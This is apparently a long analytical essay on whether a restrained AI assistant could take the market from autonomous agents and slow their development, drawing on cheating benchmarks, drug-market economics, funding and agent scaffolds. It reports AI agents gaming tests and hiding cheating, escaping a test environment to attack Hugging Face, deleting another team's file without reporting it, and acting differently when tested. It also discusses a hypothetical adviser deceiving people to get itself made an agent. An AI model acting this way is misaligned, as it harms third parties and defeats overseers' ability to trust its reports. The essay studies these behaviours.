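How narrow an agent's aims are depends on its instructions. "Book me a flight to Lisbon for under $600" is a small goal that ends with the booking. "Make as much money as you can" is open-ended, and a perfectly obedient agent would pursue it indefinitely. Obedience keeps an agent from adding its own goals, but customers can still give it open-ended ones. So even if obedient agents took the whole market, some would still be autonomous.

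Narrow motives help sales because buyers want agents that follow instructions. If an accountant's agent ignores her instructions, or does much more than she asked, it wastes her time and money. She treats this like any other serious error and looks for a better agent. The seller then has to fix the problem or lose customers. If no seller can fix it, buyers will restrict what their agents can do or go back to using AI only for advice, which also favours narrow motives.

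Users notice when AI agents overreach. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, and 43.4 per cent concern overeagerness and 17.2 per cent destructive actions. Only 6.0 per cent concern reward hacking, in which an agent meets the measure of success without properly doing the job, and 1.2 per cent concern tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't show how common each fault is, since people report only what they notice. Users can easily catch an agent that rewrites a file nobody mentioned, but they may mistake a faked passing test for good work.

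### Failures that buyers do not see

The main objection to relying on the market for obedience is that users don't notice every failure. Suppose agent A disobeys in 4 per cent of tasks and its users always notice, while agent B disobeys in 8 per cent and its users notice a quarter of the time. Buyers see a failure rate of 4 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B. If they go by experience, they will choose B, which disobeys twice as often. A seller who trains an agent only on the failures that users report could unintentionally make it more like B.

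Models conceal some of their failures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much undetected cheating can mislead a buyer who relies on test scores. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. In the other passes they cheated, for example by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's files.

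The study also tested obedience by telling the models not to cheat in the other two sets of instructions. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more often when given an instruction not to. Puzzles with answers on the web offer more temptation than most office work, so these rates may not carry over to other jobs.

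Some failures please the buyer. If a travel agent gets a refund by inventing an illness, the traveller sees only the money in her account. Other failures hurt people who aren't customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. An OpenAI customer whose work went smoothly had no direct financial reason to leave.

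### Cheating rates and sales

Buyers can punish hidden failures if someone else finds and publishes them. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, began doing this for 20 models on 1 December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. The table gives some of the results, with some figures from Faisal.

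| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell heavily to businesses, as you would expect if obedience helped sales. But the causation could run the other way, since companies with large revenues can spend more on training and testing. Newer models also tend to cheat less than older ones from the same developer, as with the two versions of Opus. The commercial pressure to prevent cheating can't be overwhelming if two large companies released models that cheat in over half of their runs.

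No published sales figures show customers moving towards the models that cheat less. Customers could not have used these scores until December, so earlier sales can reflect only what they had noticed or read elsewhere. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in Ramp's customer count dates from April and could have many causes. A better test would be whether spending shifts between models of similar price and ability in the months after the scores were published. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which suggests that developers care about their results but does not show that customers do.

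Customers would have good reason to care about cheating rates if real tasks resembled the tests. If each incident cost a buyer $500, cutting the rate from 8.0 per cent to 0.8 per cent would save her an average of $36 a task. If she noticed only a quarter of the incidents, she would see a saving of only $9. Publishing reliable cheating rates could therefore make obedience worth four times as much to a seller.

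However, the scores will not give buyers a simple ranking. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, so it may be hardly better than Gemini 4 Neon. The companies also rank differently on resistance to prompt injection. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that the two most resistant models were from Google's Gemini 4 family, with attacks succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time.

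A low cheating rate is also limited evidence of narrow aims. Bengio warns that the most advanced models can tell when someone is testing them and behave differently. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on models from the two best-scoring developers took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation in 2026.

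Cheating can also come from too narrow an aim. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The agent achieved its assigned goal, which did not mention the other team. Customers want agents to respect many limits they never think to state, so the most literal agent is unlikely to sell best.

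Commercial pressure against cheating might also reduce more dangerous behaviour. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. If cheating and misalignment have a common cause, customers who demand honest work could be making models somewhat safer without knowing it. But if sellers remove only the cheating that customers can detect, their models may just be better at hiding it.

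### How large a safety cost a leader could bear

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, used the term "alignment tax" in his 2019 talk *Current Work in AI Alignment* for what developers give up by insisting on an AI that tries to do what people want, compared with the best AI they could build without that condition. If they gave up nothing, nobody would have a reason to build the unsafe version. At the other extreme, no safe system could do the job, however much money developers spent. Between these extremes, technical research can reduce the loss, or people can find ways to get developers to accept it.

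The market-dominance route demands more than willingness to pay. The leader has to bear the cost and still outsell rivals who don't. Suppose a rival's agent saves a customer labour worth V, and the restricted agent saves a fraction d less. The customer will still choose the restricted agent if

d × V < m + s

where m is how much less the leader charges and s is the cost of the errors that she can see she avoids.

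For the accountant, V is $90. If competition has pushed the rival's price down to the cost of computing and the leader has the same costs, the leader can't charge less without losing money. If the leader's visible error rate is one percentage point lower and each error costs $500, s is $5 and the leader can give up at most about 5.6 per cent of its performance. If the rival charges $20 more than computing costs, the limit rises to about 28 per cent. But a leader that gave up that much would earn nothing above its computing costs and could not pay for the research it needs to stay ahead.

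A seller can bear a higher computing bill much more easily than a loss of ability. Doubling the accountant's computing bill from $10 to $20 hurts the seller no more than losing 11 per cent of the agent's performance would. Scientist AI might therefore be competitive if it used twice as much computing to check its reasoning, but it would not be if it could do only half the work.

A large company could also afford the one-off cost of switching designs. If a full-scale Scientist AI cost $3 billion to train, that would be about 86 times what LawZero had raised, but only 4 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Losing time is the greater risk for a leading company. Wiblin imagines a company moving 20 per cent of its staff to the new design and falling behind its main competitor when the gamble fails. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every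 seven months, a product three months behind the best agent can handle tasks about three quarters as long, and a product a year behind can handle tasks less than a third as long.

A handicap that slows research is the hardest to overcome, because the gap keeps growing. A developer that improves its models 10 per cent more slowly than its rivals will be six months behind after five years, and its product will handle tasks only about 55 per cent as long as theirs can. If Scientist AI learns more slowly because it can't explore, that could matter more to its sales than the billions needed to train it.

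Instruction-following agents start with an advantage because customers count obedience as part of performance. Fixing the disobedience customers complain about can pay for itself. Finding disobedience they never notice costs money and may not increase sales, so a rival can skip that work and lose nothing until an outsider looks for the disobedience and publishes the results.

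## Whether lost sales would slow agent development

If a restricted assistant took most of the market anyway, companies that build agents would earn less than they had hoped, but the market-dominance route works only if they also progress more slowly. Expected sales give a company a reason to do research, and present sales help pay for it, usually at a lower cost than borrowing or selling shares. A developer with rich investors can manage without present sales for years, but it still needs some reason to expect a reward.

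### What drug companies do when a market changes

The market-size effect is the change in research that follows from a change in expected sales. Economists usually express it as an elasticity, the percentage change in new products for each 1 per cent change in the market. There is no good estimate for AI agents. Some of the most careful estimates come from medicines, where researchers can count new products and find out who takes them.

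A good drug creates its own market, so large markets and many new drugs would go together even if sales had no effect on research. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boomers. They worked out how much people of each age used each category of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how the potential market changed as the population aged and incomes changed. A new drug doesn't quickly change how many people are middle-aged, so if approvals follow these changes in the market, the market is probably driving the research. Over about 30 years, new drugs became less common in the categories used mostly by young people and more common in those used mostly by the middle-aged.

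A 1 per cent rise in the potential market led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs, and to 4 to 6 per cent more drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States. The response is smaller when measured against actual sales, which another set of data suggested rose about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the potential market. A 1 per cent rise in actual sales therefore corresponds to about 1 per cent more new drugs.

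Acemoglu and Linn's theory leads to nearly the same result. Companies compete to replace the best drug in a category, and they keep adding research until another dollar would no longer pay. Their yearly spending is then

z = π − r ÷ δ

where π is the yearly profit from owning the best drug, r is the interest rate and δ is the average number of breakthroughs per dollar of research. If the best drug earns $10 billion a year, a breakthrough costs $10 billion on average and the interest rate is 5 per cent, companies spend $9.5 billion a year on research. If 80 per cent of the profit disappears, they spend $1.5 billion, a fall of 84 per cent. Once the profit drops below $0.5 billion, they spend nothing. So a market can starve a technology completely, at least in a model where nobody does research for any reason except profit.

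Companies decide what to develop based on the profits they expect once the product is ready. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, and Acemoglu and Linn infer from the timing of new drugs that companies respond to market changes 10 to 20 years in advance. Agent developers work much faster, but they also invest with future customers in mind. If they thought buyers would return as soon as agents became reliable, a few years of poor sales would give them little reason to stop.

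A later study, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015), found a much weaker response. They estimated an elasticity of 0.23, so a market 10 per cent larger brings only about 2.3 per cent more new drugs. Each additional drug required $2.5 billion of extra revenue on average. They used sales data from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007 to estimate a drug's lifetime revenue. To separate cause from effect, they used changes in population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases, which affect sales but which a new drug hardly alters within a few years.

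The two studies cover different years and countries and use different statistical methods, so no single reason explains the gap. Dubois and colleagues counted only new chemical compounds, but that can't be the main reason, because Acemoglu and Linn found at least as strong a response for new compounds as for other drugs. Dubois and colleagues suggest that earlier studies used data from the American market, where profit margins were higher and a dollar of sales was worth more to a company, and that discovery has become harder as companies use up the easy ideas and have to run more expensive trials.

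The second suggestion matters a great deal for agents, because it could mean that an assistant can take away most of the money for agent research without preventing most of the progress. If companies enter a market until they just break even, total revenue equals the number of new drugs times the cost of each. With a constant cost, 10 per cent more revenue would bring 10 per cent more drugs. If it brings only 2.3 per cent more, the cost per drug must rise by about 7.5 per cent. Research spending may therefore respond to sales much more strongly than discoveries do, because the last dollars go to the least promising projects.

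Other estimates vary widely. Dubois and colleagues report that earlier studies of new drugs mostly found elasticities of around 0.5. But when the American government began subsidising prescriptions for older people, early clinical trials rose by 2.8 per cent for each 1 per cent of market growth. Many trials fail, so the number of useful drugs may have risen by much less.

### When a lead attracts more research

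A restricted assistant might hurt its rivals more than these estimates suggest if its lead kept growing. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, describes how a lead can keep growing. In his model, customers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Some naturally prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

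Suppose a customer would pay $100 more for an agent than for an assistant, and each earlier customer adds 10 cents to a product's value. She will still choose the assistant once it is more than 1,000 customers ahead, because that lead is worth more than $100 to her. From then on everyone chooses the assistant, so its lead keeps growing. Arthur proved that one of the two technologies must eventually win in this way, and that it may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run. Early luck could therefore be enough for the assistant to win.

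His basic model assumes that nobody owns the technologies. But an agent developer owns its product and, with enough money, could sell it below cost until it had won back enough customers to compete. The model also requires the benefit to new customers to keep growing as more people use a product, and it isn't clear that it does here. An accountant gains little when a thousandth other accountant starts using the same assistant, unless the seller spends the extra revenue on improving it.

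Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues examined the research side in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). They asked what makes researchers work on clean energy or dirty energy when both are free to follow the profits. A larger market and a more advanced technology to build on attract researchers to the leader. Scarcity pulls the other way, because the weaker technology's product commands a higher price. If technology 1 is at level A₁ and technology 2 at A₂, and they are otherwise alike, research on the first is roughly

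(A₁ ÷ A₂)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

times as profitable as research on the second. Here α is the share of machines in production and ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two products. With α at a third and ε at 3, being twice as advanced makes research about 2.5 times as profitable. With ε at 0.5, it makes research only about 0.8 times as profitable, so researchers move to the laggard.

Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that temporary taxes and research subsidies can be enough to shift research from dirty to clean energy if the two are close substitutes. Once clean energy was ahead, profit would keep researchers working on it. A popular assistant might shift research away from autonomous agents in the same way, without government intervention.

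But assistants and agents may not be close enough substitutes. A firm that uses an assistant to plan a project and agents to carry it out will want more agents as its plans improve. The model also treats the two kinds of research as separate, which is reasonable for solar panels and coal plants but doubtful for two products built on the same language model. Agents already lead where businesses spend the most, so for now these forces probably help them.

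### How long a programme would take

The drug estimates give a rough idea of how much lost sales could delay agents. Suppose a capable autonomous agent is two years away at the current pace of research, and assistants take 80 per cent of the sales that agents would have made. If research output depends on sales with elasticity e, agent research continues at 0.2^e of its former pace, and the agent takes 2 ÷ 0.2^e years to develop.

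| Elasticity | Pace of agent research | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 69% | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 45% | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 20% | 10 years |

The market-dominance route would delay agent development by less than a year using the estimate from Dubois and colleagues, and by eight years using the one from Acemoglu and Linn. Neither study covered a market that lost four fifths of its sales, so the table extrapolates far beyond their results. The elasticity of 2.8 for early clinical trials would give a delay of about 180 years, which is a good reason not to trust this kind of arithmetic too far.

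The example also assumes that every sale assistants make would otherwise have gone to agents. If agents would have had only 60 per cent of the market and end up with 20 per cent, they lose two thirds of their sales instead of four fifths. The programme then takes 2.6 years with an elasticity of 0.23 and six years with an elasticity of 1.

Even a small share of a fast-growing market can be a lot of money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times as high as a year earlier. A fifth of a market that grew that fast would be about two and a half times the size of the whole market a year earlier. Agent developers left with that share would still earn more than they used to, though less than they might have.

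The most important assumption, that the programme has a fixed total cost, is probably wrong, because chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods, including methods that competitors publish. Suppose a dollar buys twice as much progress each year, and the programme would still take two years with full funding. With 20 per cent of the funding, it would take four years instead of ten, because most of the work would be done later, when it costs less. With 69 per cent, it would take about 2.4 years.

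A poor developer can also copy a rich one's model. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

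Lost sales could slow agent development more than the table suggests, because single projects can be so expensive. If a training run costs $3 billion, a developer with $600 million a year can't get a fifth of the progress by paying for a fifth of the run. It has to save for five years, find a partner or give up.

The table further assumes that all the money for agent research depends on sales of agents. If only a fraction f does, research continues at

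(1 − f) + f × 0.2^e

of its former pace. With an elasticity of 1 and half of the money coming from elsewhere, that is 60 per cent, and the two-year programme takes 3.3 years instead of ten.

### Money that does not come from selling agents

Investors are the most obvious alternative to customers as a source of money. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In the third quarter it had costs of about $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. If it lost 80 per cent of its revenue and cut no costs, it would be short of about $14 billion a quarter, and its money would last a little over two years. That is long enough to finish the programme in the example at full speed. The money would probably last longer, because serving fewer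 customers costs less and $2 billion of the quarter's costs were non-cash charges.

Anthropic's computing contracts make the effect of lost sales harder to predict. According to Rijo, the company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. Fried adds that these obligations run for years and include minimum payments, while many customers pay by usage and can leave. A collapse in sales could therefore bankrupt Anthropic sooner than one would expect from its cash alone. Until then, it would have many idle computers that it had to pay for anyway, and research would be an obvious use for them.

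Investors might demand cuts before the money ran out, but they would have trouble forcing Anthropic to make them, because its founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Investors can still refuse to put in more, and they are unlikely to supply another $141 billion for a product that customers have rejected. Their money can postpone the effect of lost sales for years, though probably not forever.

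Google and Meta need investors less. Their annual reports for 2024 show profits of about $100 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet, and $62 billion for Meta, mostly from advertising. Alphabet's profit that year was about three quarters of what Anthropic had in reserve. Both companies could pay for agent research even if they never sold an agent. They also have a reason to do so. Agents that search and shop for people could take customers away from advertising, and a company may accept losses on a new product to protect its main business.

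If the seller of a winning assistant rented computers from a rival that builds agents, some of the assistant's revenue would go to that rival. Such payments could be large. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud computing.

Armed forces don't need an agent to make money. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for its use. The maximum for each contract is little more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so military spending at that level could not replace commercial sales. The department's 2026 budget request also included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles. Still, a government that thought an enemy was about to build autonomous agents could increase its spending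 many times over, and assistants' popularity with consumers would give it no reason to hold back.

### Agents that laboratories build for themselves

An AI developer can profit from an agent it never sells by using it for research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that when OpenAI's staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent of them without help in October, compared with 23 per cent in March. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46 per cent doesn't mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models.

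OpenAI spends heavily on this work. Its staff already generate nearly all their output tokens with Codex. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price to run its own models. But it could rent out the same computers or use them to serve customers, so it must think the agents' research is worth a good deal.

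Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the last stage as "closing the loop", when agents can build and train new models themselves. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. On that reading, Anthropic would want autonomous agents for research even if no customer wanted them.

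The agents already seem to be speeding up the work, but it is hard to tell by how much. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Demirer and colleagues found with other programmers that the amount of code can grow much faster than the amount of finished software, so eightfold is surely too high for research as a whole. An independent monitoring group estimated in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Some of that speedup could come from more staff and computers.

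Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI. On 2 November the company told investors it might "imminently" meet that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said eight days later that it had met it, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, the model it had just released, met the threshold. A company about to sell shares has an interest in making its research sound exciting, but it also risks lawsuits if it misleads investors.

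If agents doubled the pace of research, the fully funded programme in the example would take one year. After the loss of sales, it would take about 1.4 years with an elasticity of 0.23 and five years with an elasticity of 1. Lost sales would slow the work by the same proportion as before, but the delay would be half as long.

These research agents could remain supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese article on the amended prospectus, quotes Anthropic as saying that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was considering changing its safety policy to ensure that people stay in control. That would restrict the agents' autonomy, but because of Anthropic's own decision rather than what customers buy.

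### Shutting agents out of platforms

A dominant company could also reduce agent sales, even if buyers preferred agents, by blocking agents from the services they need. An agent that can't log in to a shop, a bank or an email account can do little more than give advice, so customers will pay less for it.

Amazon has tried to block Perplexity's AI assistant, which is part of the Comet browser and can shop on Amazon for its user. The two companies have been fighting over it in public since November 2025 (Campbell 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction that kept the assistant out of its customers' accounts. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August and sent the case back to the lower court.

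Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon had relied on a federal law against computer hacking and a similar Californian one, which apply to a person who gains access without permission. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never connect to Amazon directly. The judges therefore treated the assistant as a tool and the shopper as the person gaining access. They also thought that a ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

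Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, and could presumably close the accounts of customers who break them. The ruling may also protect supervised agents better than autonomous ones. The judges noted that Comet's assistant can't work entirely on its own, because it needs directions from the user as well as instructions from Perplexity. An agent that runs for weeks on its developer's servers and logs in to Amazon from there would be in a weaker legal position.

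Even a complete victory for Amazon would have cost agent developers little revenue, because shopping is a small part of what agents do. It might also have only moved sales from one agent to another. Amazon does not seem to object to agents in general, since it has tested its own, Buy for Me, which makes purchases from other shops' websites.

The large cloud companies could do much more harm. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If all three refused to sell agents there, developers would lose their easiest route to many business customers. But these companies have also invested in Anthropic, supply its computers, and sell AI products that compete with Claude. They make money when customers run agents, so they are unlikely to shut agents out to benefit a more restrained assistant.

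## How a successful assistant leads to agents

The market-dominance route relies on assistants winning money that would otherwise go to agents. But a good assistant is also most of what anyone needs to build an agent. If it is profitable, the profits can fund agents, or its seller may be tempted to add them. If these effects are strong enough, the assistant's success will lead to the agents the plan was meant to prevent.

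### From adviser to agent in a few lines

Suppose a company sells a model that only answers questions. A customer can write a program like this around it:

```
goal = "Book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on 3 May"
history = empty list

repeat:
    step = ask_adviser(goal, history, "What should I do next?")
    if step is "finished": stop
    result = execute(step)
    add step and result to history
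```

The adviser still does nothing except answer. The execute function is ordinary software that clicks the button, runs the command or sends the message that the answer describes. The adviser receives the history of what happened, for example that the flight had sold out, and can take this into account in its next answer.

If this program waited for the customer's approval before each step, it would be a supervised agent. If she instead changed the goal to "make as much money as you can" and deleted the line that stops the program, she would have an autonomous one. The goal is part of her program, so the model's narrow motivation doesn't carry over to the whole system. A program can use a model that has no interest in money to work out how to get more of it. Bengio's plan for extending Scientist AI to agents likewise puts a predictor that has no goals inside a system that chooses actions.

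People began turning chatbots into agents within months of ChatGPT's launch. In 2023 a ChatGPT user could ask only one question at a time and had to refine her questions by hand (SiliconANGLE, 2023). On 30 March that year, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small games and software company, released AutoGPT. His program had the model split a goal into smaller tasks and then prompted it for each one, so the user didn't have to write what Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?* calls "numerous human prompts". The project's own page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, described it as an experiment. AutoGPT showed that a chatbot was easy to convert, but it often went round in circles, so it didn't show that the resulting agent was much use.

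OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, runs essentially the same loop but is far more useful. *ClawMobile* (2026) describes how the model receives the conversation so far and proposes actions, then OpenClaw executes them and sends back the results, until the model replies with text alone. Users give it orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and an optional timer lets it start work without a prompt. All Things Open's *OpenClaw* reports that one developer's agent negotiated thousands of dollars off the price of a car by email while he slept.

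Users can choose which model OpenClaw runs on, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. In an interview for *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex at OpenAI, similarly described agents in general as a model and a harness (another word for a scaffold). He said that very little of an agent is specific to coding.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested such combinations on 350 real software problems in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. With a Chinese model called GLM 5.1, OpenClaw solved 71.2 per cent of the problems for about $1 each, and six other general-purpose scaffolds solved between 62.9 and 73.1 per cent. The parts have to fit together. When the researchers connected the same model to the test with minimal software, it solved only 19.3 per cent, largely because the test could not apply most of the changes the model submitted.

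The seller of an advice-only assistant could skip the tool-use training that developers give models like these. Customers who turned its model into an agent might then get something closer to AutoGPT. But the main skill an agent needs is reading an error message and working out what to try next, and people also want that from an adviser. The seller would find it hard to improve its advice without also improving the agents that customers build from its model.

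### What the seller can veto

A seller that runs the model on its own computers can resist its conversion into an agent by banning scaffolds in its terms of service or limiting how many questions a customer may ask. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) contrasts the dozens or hundreds of prompts that a person might send in a day with the thousands of requests that a coding agent can make. A cap of 200 questions a day would bother few people, but an agent that asked for a new step every 30 seconds would reach it in 100 minutes. The cap would also drive away some of the seller's best customers, the companies that build the model into their own software.

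Anthropic used its veto in April 2026, though to save computing power rather than to prevent autonomy. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that the company stopped customers from running OpenClaw on flat-rate Claude subscriptions but still let them run it if they paid by usage.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, permanently gives up its veto. Anyone can copy the file and run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't count the questions, close an account or take the model back. Users can also train the model further, for example to use tools or to stop refusing requests. After Anthropic's change in April, some OpenClaw users looked into running models locally for this kind of freedom. The market-dominance route therefore works only if the winning assistant's weights stay secret and no other developer publishes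 a model that is nearly as good.

Conversion is a particular problem for a plan that relies on starving agents of money. OpenClaw began as one programmer's side project and sells nothing, so lost sales can't bankrupt it. The underlying model is expensive to train, but the assistant's customers would be paying for that. Large companies can also learn what to build from a popular scaffold. Kahn reports that after OpenClaw became popular, Perplexity launched Computer, Microsoft launched a similar product called Copilot Tasks, and OpenAI hired Steinberger.

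### When the best advice is to build an agent

An AI adviser might even recommend turning itself into an agent, as Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a very capable AI for the best plan to reach a goal with their money, energy and influence. The AI is also one of their resources, and may be the most powerful one. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes. The plan could also do this indirectly, as a side effect of a complicated project or by leading people to consult the AI so often that they end up doing whatever it recommends.

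Some readers objected that ordinary questions leave no room for such plans. Someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells gets a route, and they argued that an AI told to do one limited thing and stop should not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that an AI could follow those instructions by suggesting a plan and then stopping, and the plan could still be to make it an agent. His reply is convincing for an adviser that can propose anything, but it doesn't apply to Google Maps, which can only return routes. A seller could therefore avoid the problem by limiting the kinds of answer its product gives, though this would make the product less useful.

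Another objection was that an AI that can plan its own conversion into an agent must already be one. Armstrong answered that the AI might just rank plans by quality, with "use this piece of software as an agent" at the top.

If the AI recommended this openly, people could refuse. But suppose it ranks plans by their chance of success. An honest description would alarm people, and they would stop the plan. If the AI made the same plan sound wonderful for everyone, nobody would object until it was too late, so the AI would rank the misleading version higher and deceive people without intending to. This happens only if the AI takes into account how people will react to its wording, and LawZero's training method aims to remove that kind of incentive.

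Armstrong called his argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one about AI goals, and said the hard part was finding out how far it applied outside toy examples. The commercial version of the argument works without a hidden plan or a superintelligent adviser. If a shopkeeper asks how to deal with 300 refund requests a week, the best advice may well be to get an AI agent. An assistant that left this out would give her worse advice than a competitor that suggested it.

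### From ChatGPT to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a chatbot in November 2022. Less than two months later, Microsoft announced a multi-billion-dollar investment in the company. OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion in October 2024 and announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025.

OpenAI began early to let ChatGPT take actions. In March 2023 it announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to other companies' services, such as travel booking, and in January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Codex followed that spring. In April 2026 the company introduced agents that a team can share and that keep working in the cloud while the team is away. In *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI calls them "an evolution of GPTs", the customised chatbots it had offered since 2023.

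OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it can work for hours across a user's apps and files and run scheduled tasks while she is away, and she decides when it needs her approval. OpenAI described this as taking ChatGPT "beyond answering questions". OpenAI also put Chat, Work and Codex side by side in its desktop app on every plan, including the free one.

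Codex had about 1.6 million weekly users in early March and 6 million on 12 July. By 21 July, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 10 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they count people rather than payments, including everyone who was trying out a new product. Still, OpenAI could add the agent to an app these users already had, while most companies would have to find that many users and persuade them to install something.

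ChatGPT shows that a conversational product can attract the customers and investors that a company needs to build agents. It is poor evidence of what a company committed to advice would do, because OpenAI never meant to limit itself to advice. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence, which it aims to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. Later investors were partly buying a share in future agents, so a company that had sworn off agents might have raised much less. OpenAI was also spending more than it earned, which suggests that ChatGPT helped finance agents mainly by impressing investors.

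A seller that kept its promise would still help agent developers. Its orders would pay for the development of better chips, which other companies could buy too. Its engineers would learn how to train large models and could take that knowledge to a new employer. Investors who saw it succeed would also look for other AI companies to back, and they wouldn't have to choose another restricted one.

### Why a restrained leader attracts rivals

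Suppose a leading company and a smaller rival each decide whether to sell only advice or to sell agents as well. The table shows invented yearly profits in billions of dollars, with the leader's first.

| | Rival sells only advice | Rival also sells agents |
|---|---|---|
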